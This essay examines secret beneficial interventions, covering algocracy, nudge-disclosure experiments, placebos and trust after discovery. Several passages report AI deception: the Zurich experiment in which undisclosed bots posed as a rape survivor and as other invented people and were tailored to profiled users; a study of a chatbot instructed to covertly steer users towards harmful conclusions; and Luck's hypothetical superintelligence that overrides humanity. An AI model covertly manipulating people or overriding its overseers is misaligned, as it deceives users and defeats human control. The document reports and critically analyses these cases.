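In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. He says explicitly that he doesn't mean machines seizing power for their own ends. In an algocracy, an algorithm might pick out people for a tax audit, and officials might still be free to reject its choices.

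Danaher worries that algorithmic decision systems collect people's data covertly (hiddenness) and that people cannot understand the basis for their decisions (opacity). He considers opacity at least as serious as hiddenness. He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. In his view, people subject to coercion must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose.

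One of his examples is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Workers know why the company does this, but they need the software to guide them to each item. The managers could presumably switch it off, but then nobody could find anything. Depending on a system therefore makes the power to overrule it less useful.

Danaher thus assumes that people may keep the formal right to intervene but lose the understanding needed to use it well. He doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers might not be able to follow the system's reasoning, and if only a few experts could, everyone else would have to defer to them. He also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant, but most people would rely on others to build it and might simply do as it advised.

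He doesn't conclude that governments should give up these systems. They might catch more tax evaders, and careful designers might make them less biased than officials. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. It then questions whether algorithms have such duties. Even if they do not, a ministry or company that uses an algorithm has duties of its own. The objection still improves on Danaher's argument by drawing attention to what opacity prevents people from doing, such as challenging a mistake.

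### Whether anyone could be free of domination

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the republican ideal is impossible to achieve, because a people strong enough to resist domination by their government could also dominate any individual. So each citizen is at the mercy of either the government or everyone else.

A wider version of the objection is that any sufficiently large group could overpower anyone, so everybody is always dominated. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent that has power over you from the possibility that such an agent might form. Strangers who could gang up on you are not yet such an agent if they have not organised and do not know that the others would join in. He contrasts them with hostile racists in a café who each know that the rest would back them if they told a customer to leave. The racists already dominate the customer,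 even if none of them acts.

This answers the wider objection fairly well. It is less effective against Simpson's original point, because a people able to control its government is already a team that knows its strength, not a crowd of strangers. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit summarise the charge as being that republicans want the law to protect each individual robustly and also want the people to control the state as a team.

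A better answer distinguishes stopping a government from acting through it. Residents who refuse to pay their water bills might force a council to abandon an additive, but they can't use that refusal to drug a neighbour. Courts and constitutional rights can also make it harder for a majority to turn the state against one person. A majority determined to abolish those protections might still succeed, so Simpson's argument does show that no one can be perfectly free of domination. But Pettit asks only for adequate protection, and domination comes in degrees. A resident is much better protected against a council that her neighbours can vote out than against a ministry nobody knows about.

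### Whether the complaint is really about inferiority

Niko Kolodny is sympathetic to republicans but thinks they have misidentified the problem. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object to slavery and caste because these set one person beneath another. According to Pettit, Kolodny considers it odd to complain that someone might treat you badly in another possible world when they treat you well in this one. Kolodny also raises the wider objection about groups, and concludes that domination would be inescapable on the republican view.

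Pettit answers that power is a fact about the actual world. The boss in his example can fire the employee today, whether or not he ever does. This seems right, and it matters especially for hidden interventions, because people who cannot see what an official is doing have to consider what the official is able to do.

The night repair also counts against Kolodny's explanation, because the owner has a complaint even though the stranger does not rank above them and the two have no relationship. Inferiority more convincingly explains the wrong in the secret enhancer case, where a few people appoint themselves to improve everyone else's character.

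Pettit also argues that, on Kolodny's account, subordination exists only if the people concerned are aware of it. If so, a programme kept perfectly secret would subordinate nobody. This may be unfair to Kolodny. He says that someone can be subordinate because a stronger person welcomes or exploits the difference in power, and it isn't obvious that the weaker person has to notice. Kolodny also says that officials avoid ranking above citizens partly by giving everyone an equal opportunity for "informed, autonomous influence" over decisions. In a secret programme, only the administrators have that opportunity.

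Kolodny and the republicans could therefore both condemn the enhancer. They disagree more about companies, since Kolodny thinks that only a human being can rank above another. In his view, a user's complaint would be against the platform's managers, who might largely answer it by sincerely regretting their power and using it considerately. Republicans would want outside control even over managers like these. The republican rule is safer for powers that users cannot see, because users have no good way to learn the managers' attitudes.

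### When the benefit is large enough

A plainer reply to republicans is that freedom from domination is one good among several, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Luck makes this argument about friendly AI. He imagines that humanity becomes so corrupt that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might rival it. The attack goes ahead if a superintelligent AI can never act against humanity's interests, but the AI stops it if it can. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the AI dominates humanity in it. He adds that parents dominate their children, and that removing this power entirely would leave children without adequate care. On this view, people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

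Republicans can accept much of this. Pettit describes the domination of a choice as bad as far as it goes, so something else might matter more. The stranger was right to break in if the wiring would have started a fire before morning while a family slept upstairs.

He could also have left a note. The emergency justifies the entry but gives him no reason to hide it, because the wiring is just as safe once the family knows about the repair. Anyone who argues that a benefit outweighs domination therefore has to show that the benefit requires the uncontrolled part of the power. The benefit of fluoride does not require it, and the benefit of the feed probably doesn't either. Crutchfield claims that the benefit of the enhancer does, but nobody has shown how much risk the secrecy would remove.

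The calculation must also include other ways the same power could be used. A system for secretly giving every child a moral enhancer could deliver a different drug under the next government. Luck's example avoids this difficulty by assuming an agent that interferes only when it is right to do so, but he is not confident that a friendly AI would be such an agent. Parents are also a poor model for officials. Relatives, teachers and doctors can often see how a child is doing, and children can hold their parents to account once they grow up, whereas nobody outside a secret programme could notice that it had gone wrong.

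### What republicans can permit

Republican theorists require that citizens be able to inspect the power behind an effect, contest its use, and take it away from those who hold it. They do not object to an effect merely because people cannot perceive it.

Fluoridation can meet this standard. A resident can send tap water to a laboratory, object to the council or go to court, and voters can replace the councillors. She doesn't have to consent personally, and she can ignore the matter if she trusts others to keep watch. But these powers have to work in practice. Publishing the decision would not be enough if the council could disregard every objection without losing votes.

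A platform would have to change much more. It would have to give outsiders data on what it demotes, give authors a real appeal, and let users, or bodies acting for them, make it stop the demotions. The freedom to leave would help only if users had a comparable platform to move to.

The secret enhancer fails on every count, and making it public would not fully solve the problem. Popular control depends on people being ready to resist their government when it oversteps. A drug that made citizens more cooperative might also make them slower to object to the officials who gave it, so some people who had not taken it would need the power to end the programme.

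## Whether telling people destroys the benefit

People who defend secrecy usually say that a benefit would shrink or disappear if others knew about it. If they are wrong, an intervener could provide the same benefit openly, and the case for secrecy loses its main premise.

Telling people about a benefit could weaken its effect on each person, as it might with a placebo, or lead some people to refuse it, as Crutchfield expects with the enhancer. If 95% of people still accepted it and each got 90% of the original effect, 85.5% of the total benefit would remain. We can infer little about one kind of loss from evidence about the other, so a defender of secrecy has to say which one she expects.

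### Nudges in the dark

Most of the experiments concern nudges, largely because the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009) that nudges "work best in the dark" and lose their effect as they become more transparent. He still wanted watchful people to be able to detect each nudge, so he was asking governments to accept less effective nudges.

Someone could also use his conjecture to defend nudging people without telling them. In *The ethics of self-aware behavioural public policies*, John (2023) sets out the argument that if nudges improve people's lives by working on automatic responses, policy-makers have a reason not to make people stop and think. But John believes that governments should usually tell people and encourage them to reflect, partly because studies suggest that nudges still work when governments do this.

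Either side could be right. People who learn that someone is steering them may resist to reassert their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. But the nudge researchers have studied most is the default, the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another. People may take a notice explaining the default as advice, as with the workplace pension.

### An experiment with climate donations

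In an experiment published in 2018, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each. The students could keep the money or give some of it to a fund that bought permits from the European Union's carbon market and retired them, so that no company could use them to emit carbon dioxide.

The control group typed an amount into an empty box. Everyone else saw a button to give €8 and had to press "Different amount" to give anything else. Some of these students saw no explanation. Others read that the preselected amount might influence their decision, that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, or both.

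| What the students saw | Number of students | Average gift | Share who accepted €8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 85 | €1.82 | – |
| Default without explanation | 171 | €2.95 | 12.3% |
| Default with a warning about its influence | 162 | €3.04 | 8.0% |
| Default with its purpose | 39 | €2.92 | 15.4% |
| Default with both messages | 41 | €2.85 | 17.1% |

The unexplained default raised the average gift by €1.13, and none of the messages changed gifts by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also asked students whether the default had threatened their freedom or made them angry. The messages had no detectable effect on their answers, and students who generally resent pressure did not respond to the messages differently from the rest.

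These results do not rule out that telling people substantially weakens a default. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread of gifts suggests that the warning reduced the default's effect by at most about half. The two groups who read about the default's purpose had only about 40 students each, and their results are compatible with a loss of nearly the whole effect. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues write in a working paper that the first sessions, in Rotterdam, left the effect of the warning "somewhat inconclusive". They then recruited more students in Hamburg to settle that question, which is why the groups differ in size.

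### The experiments taken together

Pooling many experiments gives a more precise answer. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for experiments that compared a nudge with and without a message explaining it. They screened the results by hand and with machine-learning software, checked other work by the same researchers, and wrote to authors when the data were unclear. They included English-language papers published up to 20 July 2024, which came to 23 publications with 117 measured effects and 15,855 participants.

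Nudges that came with an explanation changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If a covert nudge led 50 people in 100 to do something, about 55 would do it with an explanation. The explanations had no detectable effect on people's perceptions and intentions, such as whether they trusted whoever had designed the nudge or felt that it restricted them.

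Bruns and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is narrow. Defaults account for 88% of the effects. Only two of the studies took place in the field, both on food choices, and they found a difference of just 0.02. The average was also close to zero for environmental and charitable behaviour. The largest gains came from a mixed category that included several experiments whose messages asked participants to help the researchers. Experiments with plans registered in advance found smaller average gains than the others (0.04 against 0.16), though this difference could be due to chance.

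Researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Two statistical corrections for this reduce the gain to slightly below zero, and another raises it to 0.40.

The most important check used only studies that included a group who faced no nudge, because without such a group nobody can tell whether the covert nudge had an effect that disclosure could destroy. In these studies, explained nudges lost their advantage and did about as well as covert ones. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against a large loss from disclosing ordinary defaults, but it does not establish that disclosure helps.

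### A default that lost most of its effect

Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?*, found that disclosing a default removed about three quarters of its effect. They gave about 1,100 online participants a 50-cent bonus, which they could keep or donate to UNICEF. Without a nudge, 46.0% donated. When a full donation was preselected, 61.7% did. When the researchers also explained the default, the figure fell to 50.1%.

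Their message was blunter than those in the climate experiment. They told participants that companies and organisations often use defaults to promote certain behaviour, and that this strongly affects people's choices. A reader could easily take this as a warning against a sales technique.

The finding is also less secure than it looks. The reported *p*-value of 0.025 matches a one-sided test, which checks for a change in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. Gråd and colleagues also tested disclosure with two other nudges. Donations rose by 5.4 percentage points when people were informed of a nudge that told them how many others had donated, and fell by 2.1 points when the disclosed nudge asked what was morally right. Neither change was significant, nor was the effect of disclosure across all three nudges.

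A few other experiments have had similar results. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes one in which disclosure weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. In another, when people choosing features for an imaginary apartment knew about the default, they accepted fewer luxuries but just as many environmentally friendly features. Michaelsen suspects that disclosure matters most when a nudge steers people away from what they value. If so, experiments in which most people are happy to go along with the nudge will underestimate how much disclosure weakens nudges that many people object to.

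### What a disclosure message reveals

Almost all of these experiments tested openness by showing some participants a message, but Michaelsen points out that being told about a nudge is different from understanding it. In several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about what they had just been told. In two experiments with defaults, about a third of participants noticed the preselected option even without a message, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out.

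An experiment like this could miss a large effect. Suppose that noticing the default makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept it. If the message raises the share who notice from 33% to 60%, the two groups' acceptance rates will differ by only about five points, which a small study could easily fail to detect.

A message can also influence people by itself. In one study, the message alone changed behaviour at least as much as the default it was supposed to explain. Many experiments nudge participants to answer extra questions without pay, which benefits the researchers. One message told people that complying would guarantee that the researchers could accomplish their objectives. Participants in online panels are often paid only after researchers approve their work, so they have a reason to be helpful. This pressure may explain part of the increase in compliance that Paunov (2022)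 and others found when they told people about a default beforehand.

The messages also differ in content. Michaelsen argues that to protect people from manipulation, a message should tell them both that someone is trying to influence them and what the influence is meant to achieve. The warning in the climate experiment gave only the first. Most experiments also involve small sums or imaginary choices, so participants have little reason to object to anything they learn.

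Michaelsen still thinks that if disclosure provoked strong opposition, the many experiments would have shown signs of it. That is a reasonable conclusion about the nudges researchers have mainly studied, which most people don't mind.

### Fluoride, salt and placebos

Fluoride in drinking water works whether or not people know about it, so telling them can reduce the benefit only if they avoid the water or vote to stop the programme.

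However, knowing about a benefit may itself cause discomfort. The Finnish city of Kuopio stopped fluoridating its water in November 1992, a month earlier than residents had been told. Lamberg, Hausen and Vartiainen reported in 1997 that residents described about as many symptoms during that month, when they wrongly believed the water was fluoridated, as they had while it was fluoridated. They reported fewer once they knew that fluoridation had ended. Some of the complaints apparently came from the belief rather than the fluoride, but this is an argument for explaining the evidence well, since residents who discovered a secret programme could worry even more.

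Telling people may more easily undo the benefit of reducing salt in food. Manufacturers can lower salt in small steps so that customers get used to the taste. In a trial that Girgis and colleagues published in 2003, volunteers generally did not notice when the salt in their bread fell by a quarter over six weeks. Less salt lowers blood pressure whether or not people know about it, but those who know may put the salt back. Liem and colleagues found in 2012 that people liked soup less and added more salt to it when it carried a "reduced salt" label.

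That is a reason to leave the label off the soup, but not to hide the policy. Britain's Food Standards Agency published salt targets for manufacturers and ran an advertising campaign about salt, and average salt intake in England fell by about 15% between 2003 and 2011. Nobody can say whether the publicity helped or hindered, because there is no similar country that reduced salt secretly to compare with. But the programme shows that a government can announce a policy without drawing attention to every small change.

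Placebos can work without deception, even though they seem to offer the clearest case for it. In a trial that Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues reported in 2010, half of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome received pills that the researchers openly described as placebos, and half received no pills. After three weeks, 59% of the first group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the second. In a larger trial in 2021, Anthony Lembo and colleagues found that open placebos relieved symptoms about as well as placebos that patients thought might be peppermint oil.

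These trials have limits. The patients volunteered, heard an encouraging account of what placebos can do, and rated their own symptoms. People who got no pills knew they were missing out, which may have made them gloomier about their progress. The trials also don't show that a placebo can cure a disease, but they are evidence that doctors should test whether deception is necessary before assuming it is.

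With real painkillers, secrecy can even reduce the benefit. Luana Colloca, Fabrizio Benedetti and their colleagues reviewed experiments in which some patients received a painkiller from a hidden machine while others watched a doctor give it to them. The same dose relieved less pain when patients did not know they were getting it.

### The enhancer and the feed

Nobody can run a comparable experiment with a moral enhancer until there is a drug to test. Crutchfield predicts that an open programme would fail mainly because people would refuse it, and the experiments on defaults and placebos don't measure how many people would refuse a drug meant to change their character.

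If researchers ever had such a drug, they could borrow a method from studies of alcohol and caffeine. They would give half of the participants the drug and half a placebo, and tell half of each group that they had received the drug. This would separate the effect of the substance from the effect of believing one has taken it. But a trial with volunteers would leave out the people who would refuse the drug, whom Crutchfield most wants to reach. To estimate how many people would refuse, researchers would have to offer the drug openly or ask the public, as Austin-Eames recommends.

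The evidence on the re-ranked feed is better but incomplete. Piccardi and colleagues gave their treated and control groups the same partial information, so the results do not show whether the effect would have been larger if the re-ranking had been secret, or smaller if it had been fully explained. A platform could test the effect of a full explanation by demoting hostile posts for two groups of volunteers and giving that explanation to only one group.

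### Why defaults say little about persuasion by AI

An AI system can also try to change people's minds by talking to them, for example to make them less hostile to their political opponents. The experiments on defaults do not show that such a system would work equally well if people knew what it was doing.

A default is easier to disclose than a chatbot's persuasion because it is the same for everyone and can be described in a sentence. A chatbot can use different arguments for each person and change them as the conversation goes on, so a full explanation would have to cover the whole conversation. If its operator announced only that the chatbot is meant to reduce hostility, users might still be unable to tell which facts it had left out or why it had used a particular story.

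People also respond differently to defaults and persuasion. Someone who learns about a default can accept it because it saves effort, without believing anything new. Persuasion depends on what people believe, and a speaker's hidden aim is a good reason to doubt what they say. Disclosure might therefore weaken persuasion more than a default. It might also come too late to undo persuasion, since a person can change a default donation with one click but cannot easily forget an argument that has already affected how she sees the other party.

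An experiment on AI-written messages shows why the wording of a disclosure also matters here. Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), showed about 1,600 Americans short arguments about public policies. Some participants read that an AI had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Most believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the argument changed their views.

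This is some evidence that people can find a message convincing even when they know an AI wrote it. But the label disclosed only the author, not that someone had set out to change readers' political attitudes, or how. Each person also read only one message, on a subject most people do not feel strongly about. Months of conversation with a chatbot they trust, about opponents they dislike, would be a much harder test of whether the effect survives disclosure.

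## What happens to trust when hidden help is found out

An intervener who keeps a benefit secret risks being found out. Critics of secrecy often predict that the resulting loss of trust would outweigh the benefits of secrecy, as Austin-Eames worried about disguised vaccines. Some evidence on this prediction comes from hidden interventions that have come to light and from experiments on how people react to learning about hidden aims. But losing trust is a harm only if that trust was justified.

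### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. Trust is an attitude people have towards someone, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or institution they rely on. She later described trustworthiness as being competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She thinks it is a mistake to aim simply for more trust, since people who trust a fraudster would be better off distrusting him. People need evidence of who deserves their trust, so that they can trust those who do and distrust the rest.

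Secrecy removes some of the evidence people need to judge whether an institution deserves their trust. Suppose 70% of citizens trust a ministry that is secretly giving their children a moral enhancer. They are judging the ministry by what they can see, such as its hospitals. A newspaper then reveals the programme, and trust falls to 40%. The report did not make the ministry any less trustworthy, so at least part of the fall corrects citizens' earlier overestimate of it.

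Some of the distrust may be mistaken, if parents start refusing ordinary vaccines from doctors who had nothing to do with the hidden programme. Something similar happened in Pakistan after July 2011, when people learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination rates then fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support. The discovery was not the only cause, because the Taliban used the news in propaganda against vaccines. The harm was undeserved, both for the children who went unvaccinated and for most of the health workers their parents stopped trusting.

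It is harder to say how much trust the administrators of a well-meant secret programme deserve, because they might be competent and kind but still dishonest. O'Neill argued in the same lectures that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. A long-running secret tends to need some deception. If a parent asks whether a vaccine contains anything else, a doctor who wants to protect the programme has to lie or mislead.

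### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In June 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published an experiment on whether emotions spread through social networks. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the feeds of 689,003 users, leaving out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Removing negative posts had the opposite effect.

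The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Journalists then found that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and users' inability to opt out. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused and wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified it.

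Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, recall a privacy activist who wondered whether Facebook had killed anyone with its study. The worry was not absurd, because some of the almost 700,000 people in the study were probably seriously depressed, and Facebook had not tried to identify and exclude them. Alpert and Adams also write that the study was meant to make people feel emotions including fear and depression, but this is an overstatement, because the researchers only counted positive and negative words.

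The anger did little visible harm to the company. Facebook reported 829 million daily users in June 2014 and 864 million in September. These figures suggest that a platform people cannot easily leave may lose their trust without suffering much harm. They don't show that people still trusted Facebook, since someone who distrusts it may stay because her friends are there.

It is also unclear how much of the anger was about secrecy. Facebook had always used software to choose which posts people saw, mostly without explaining how, and this had caused much less outrage. In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported that people often disapprove of an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. If that was part of the reaction to Facebook, a platform might face less anger for re-ranking everyone's feed without a test than for first testing whether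 the re-ranking helps.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta". The forum had 3.8 million members in April 2025, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive language models are. They posted 1,783 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. The Decoder reports that the comments earned 137 deltas and that members apparently noticed nothing. According to the researchers' draft, their best method succeeded 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The 137 deltas equal only about 8% of the 1,783 comments, so the researchers presumably calculated the rates from a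 smaller set.

The moderators later described the methods in a post that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers had a second model guess the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the first model could tailor its argument. The moderators said the university's ethics committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

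The researchers could claim that they were helping. People come to the forum to hear arguments against their views, and the bots supplied good ones. Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the university said the wider project was about using AI to reduce political polarisation. The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In an email that Notebookcheck quotes, they said the potential benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks.

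404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it.

### How the experiment came out

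The Zurich researchers themselves told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. Reddit had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams, but apparently without realising they belonged to a research project. The moderators complained to the university, asking it to apologise publicly and advise against publication.

At first the university's ethics commission only gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny. It judged the risks minimal and the findings important, and said it had no legal power to prevent publication. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to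 publish. They apologised and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

The main change after 26 April was that the people involved knew about the study and could object. Its benefits and risks were the same as before. The Zurich team gave much more weight to the community's objections once it had to hear them, which counts against letting researchers or officials weigh the benefits of their own secret work by themselves.

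Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, doubted that the forum could still serve its purpose. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, she asks whether members will trust that they are not talking to bots. One reader commented that this trust had been misplaced to begin with. The reader is partly right, since other people can also post undisclosed AI comments, and a member who is now warier may be judging the forum more accurately. But that member may also start to doubt real survivors who describe what happened to them, and who have done nothing to deserve it.

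None of this shows how many members lost trust. The moderators' post drew about 1,500 comments, and people who comment on a scandal are probably angrier than those who don't.

### Lying and not asking

Critics of the Zurich experiment had two distinct but easily confused complaints, that the researchers had not asked anyone's permission and that they had misled people about who was writing. Willison (2025) made both in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, calling the posts "unrequested and undisclosed".

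One moderator complained to Retraction Watch mainly about lying. The bots had said things like "I am a black man", which were plainly untrue, and Reddit forbids deceptive impersonation. The researchers also falsely told the language models that the users had consented.

The same moderator also complained that nobody had asked permission, an objection that would apply even if every comment had been true. The forum helps researchers who approach it beforehand, but the moderators said they would have refused this request. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must inform participants about risks even when those risks are low.

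Changing the details of the case helps to separate the deception from the lack of consent. If the researchers had labelled every comment as AI-generated, they would have deceived nobody, but they would still have been experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part. If members had instead agreed to a month in which some accounts might be fake, as participants in some studies agree in advance that researchers may mislead them, the complaint about consent would disappear, and so would most of the complaint about lying. A rape survivor might still resent an invented story of abuse, but she could have stayed away that month.

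In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), O'Neill argues that consent procedures matter largely because they assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. This suggests that deception and coercion are more basic issues than consent, although the case here makes consent look more basic. On her view, failing to ask members was serious because it left them with no protection against the lies.

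The Facebook study involved no invented people. The company showed users real posts and only left some out. Many people were angry anyway, so lack of consent can cause an uproar without outright lies. Alpert and Adams consider the Zurich experiment worse because it was more personal, more political, and against Reddit's rules. The moderators' complaint prominently featured the fake identities, so the lies probably added a good deal to the anger, but no one surveyed members to have them rate the lies and the lack of consent separately.

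A platform that re-ranks its users' feeds without telling them would be in much the same position as Facebook. Crutchfield's doctors would be closer to the Zurich researchers, because they would be deceiving parents.

### Warnings about a manipulative chatbot

An experiment can measure how much a particular person's trust changes, which we can't learn from public scandals. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people in the United States to get advice from a chatbot on a topic they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to push users towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might favour high-risk decisions when someone asked about managing money.

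Of these participants, 250 had an ordinary conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, the other 238 saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies, and participants could click on one to see which tactic the chatbot had used and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking to the chatbot. Those who weren't warned moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion, compared with 3.3 for those who were. Many of the warned participants still talked to the chatbot as normal, and about 40% of their messages contained no pushback.

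Afterwards, both groups rated whether the chatbot had good intentions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.02 without warnings and 3.51 with them. The unwarned group thought fairly well of the chatbot only because they did not know it was working against them. The lower rating was more accurate, so it would be odd to count the difference as damage to trust.

The researchers then told everyone about the hidden aim. The unwarned group's accuracy rating for the advice fell from 4.91 to 3.93, still well above the warned group's 3.15. The warned group had seen the tactics marked one by one, which may explain some of the gap. Smith and colleagues did not ask about the original statement again, so their results do not show whether people gave up the belief once they knew how they had come to hold it.

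Trust in AI assistants in general also fell. On the same scale, agreement that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do dropped from 5.03 to 4.52 in the unwarned group and from 4.83 to 4.26 in the warned group. Both groups also became less willing to act on an assistant's advice without checking it. The one exception was the unwarned group's belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind, which barely changed. Participants had talked to only one bad chatbot, so they may have come to distrust some systems that did not deserve it. But the experiment included no group that talked to an honest chatbot, and the researchers asked the final questions minutes after revealing the manipulation, so the size and duration of the effect are uncertain.

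These chatbots were designed to be harmful, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about hidden help. Someone who learned that a chatbot had secretly made her kinder to her political opponents might be less upset, or even grateful, but Smith and colleagues did not test this. Good intentions still may not prevent a backlash, since the Zurich researchers also said they were acting for the good of society.

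The experiment also suggests such manipulation would be hard to discover. The warnings came from the chatbot's record of the tactics it planned to use, which outsiders would not normally have. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, a language model hardly agreed with two human annotators, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

### More trust and less control

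People can also trust an institution more while feeling that they have less say over it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read three imaginary descriptions of how the government handled tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each description was one of five versions:

- people did the work;
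- AI did much of it, with benefits such as faster and more consistent decisions;
- AI brought the same benefits, but the government could no longer manage without it;
- AI brought the same benefits, but its decisions were hard to challenge;
- AI brought the same benefits, but nobody could find out how it reached its decisions.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that the public was losing control over important decisions. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

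| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, hard to understand | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits raised trust by half a point but made people feel less in control. A government that measured only trust would have considered this a success. Scharpf's distinction between input and output fits the result well, since participants credited the government for better output while feeling they had less input.

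In the rest of the table, participants who read only about the benefits trusted the government about one point more than those who also read about a serious drawback, so officials might be tempted to mention only the benefits. Selective disclosure can therefore keep trust high, much as secrecy does, even when everyone knows that the government uses AI.

The descriptions were not neutral, which makes the numbers a less reliable guide to real opinion. The version without AI emphasized delays and human error, so some of the gain in trust may have come from reading about a better service, whether or not AI provided it. The versions with drawbacks described actual failures as well as possible risks. In one, the tax authority had laid off so many experts that it could not find the cause of its own errors, and most people would trust a government less after reading that. The scenarios were also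 hypothetical, and the researchers described the AI openly. Nobody in the study first trusted a hidden system and then discovered it, so the results cannot be used to estimate how much trust a government would lose after such a discovery.

### When secrecy pays

The trust objection can be stated as a calculation. Suppose a programme produces an extra benefit *g* each year if it is run secretly rather than openly. Each year, someone discovers the secret with probability *q*. Discovery ends the programme and causes a one-time loss *L*, which should include the harm done when people stop trusting institutions that had no part in the secret.

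The programme certainly runs in its first year. The chance that it is still running in the second is 1 − *q*, in the third (1 − *q*)², and so on. The expected extra benefit is therefore *g*[1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + …], or *g*/*q*. Secrecy is worthwhile only if *g*/*q* is greater than *L*.

With *g* = 2 and *L* = 30, in whatever units measure both benefit and loss, the results are:

| Yearly chance of discovery | Average life of the secret | Expected extra benefit | Loss on discovery | Does secrecy pay? |
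|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 10 | 30 | No |
| 10% | 10 years | 20 | 30 | No |
| 5% | 20 years | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| 1% | 100 years | 200 | 30 | Yes |

Critics of secrecy can use this calculation effectively, because the extra benefit *g* is often small. Many benefits remain when the help is disclosed. With *g* = 0.5 and a 5% yearly chance of discovery, the expected gain is only 10, too little to justify secrecy. For fluoride, *g* is probably close to zero.

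Officials may also underestimate *q*. A programme like Crutchfield's would need many people to make, deliver and monitor the drug. If 500 people know the secret and each has an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, the yearly chance of discovery is 1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With the figures in the table, that would be enough to make secrecy fail.

The loss may also grow, because every year adds to the number of people the programme has deceived. If *L* rises by more than *g* each year, a programme that someone eventually discovers will have done more harm than good, however long it lasted.

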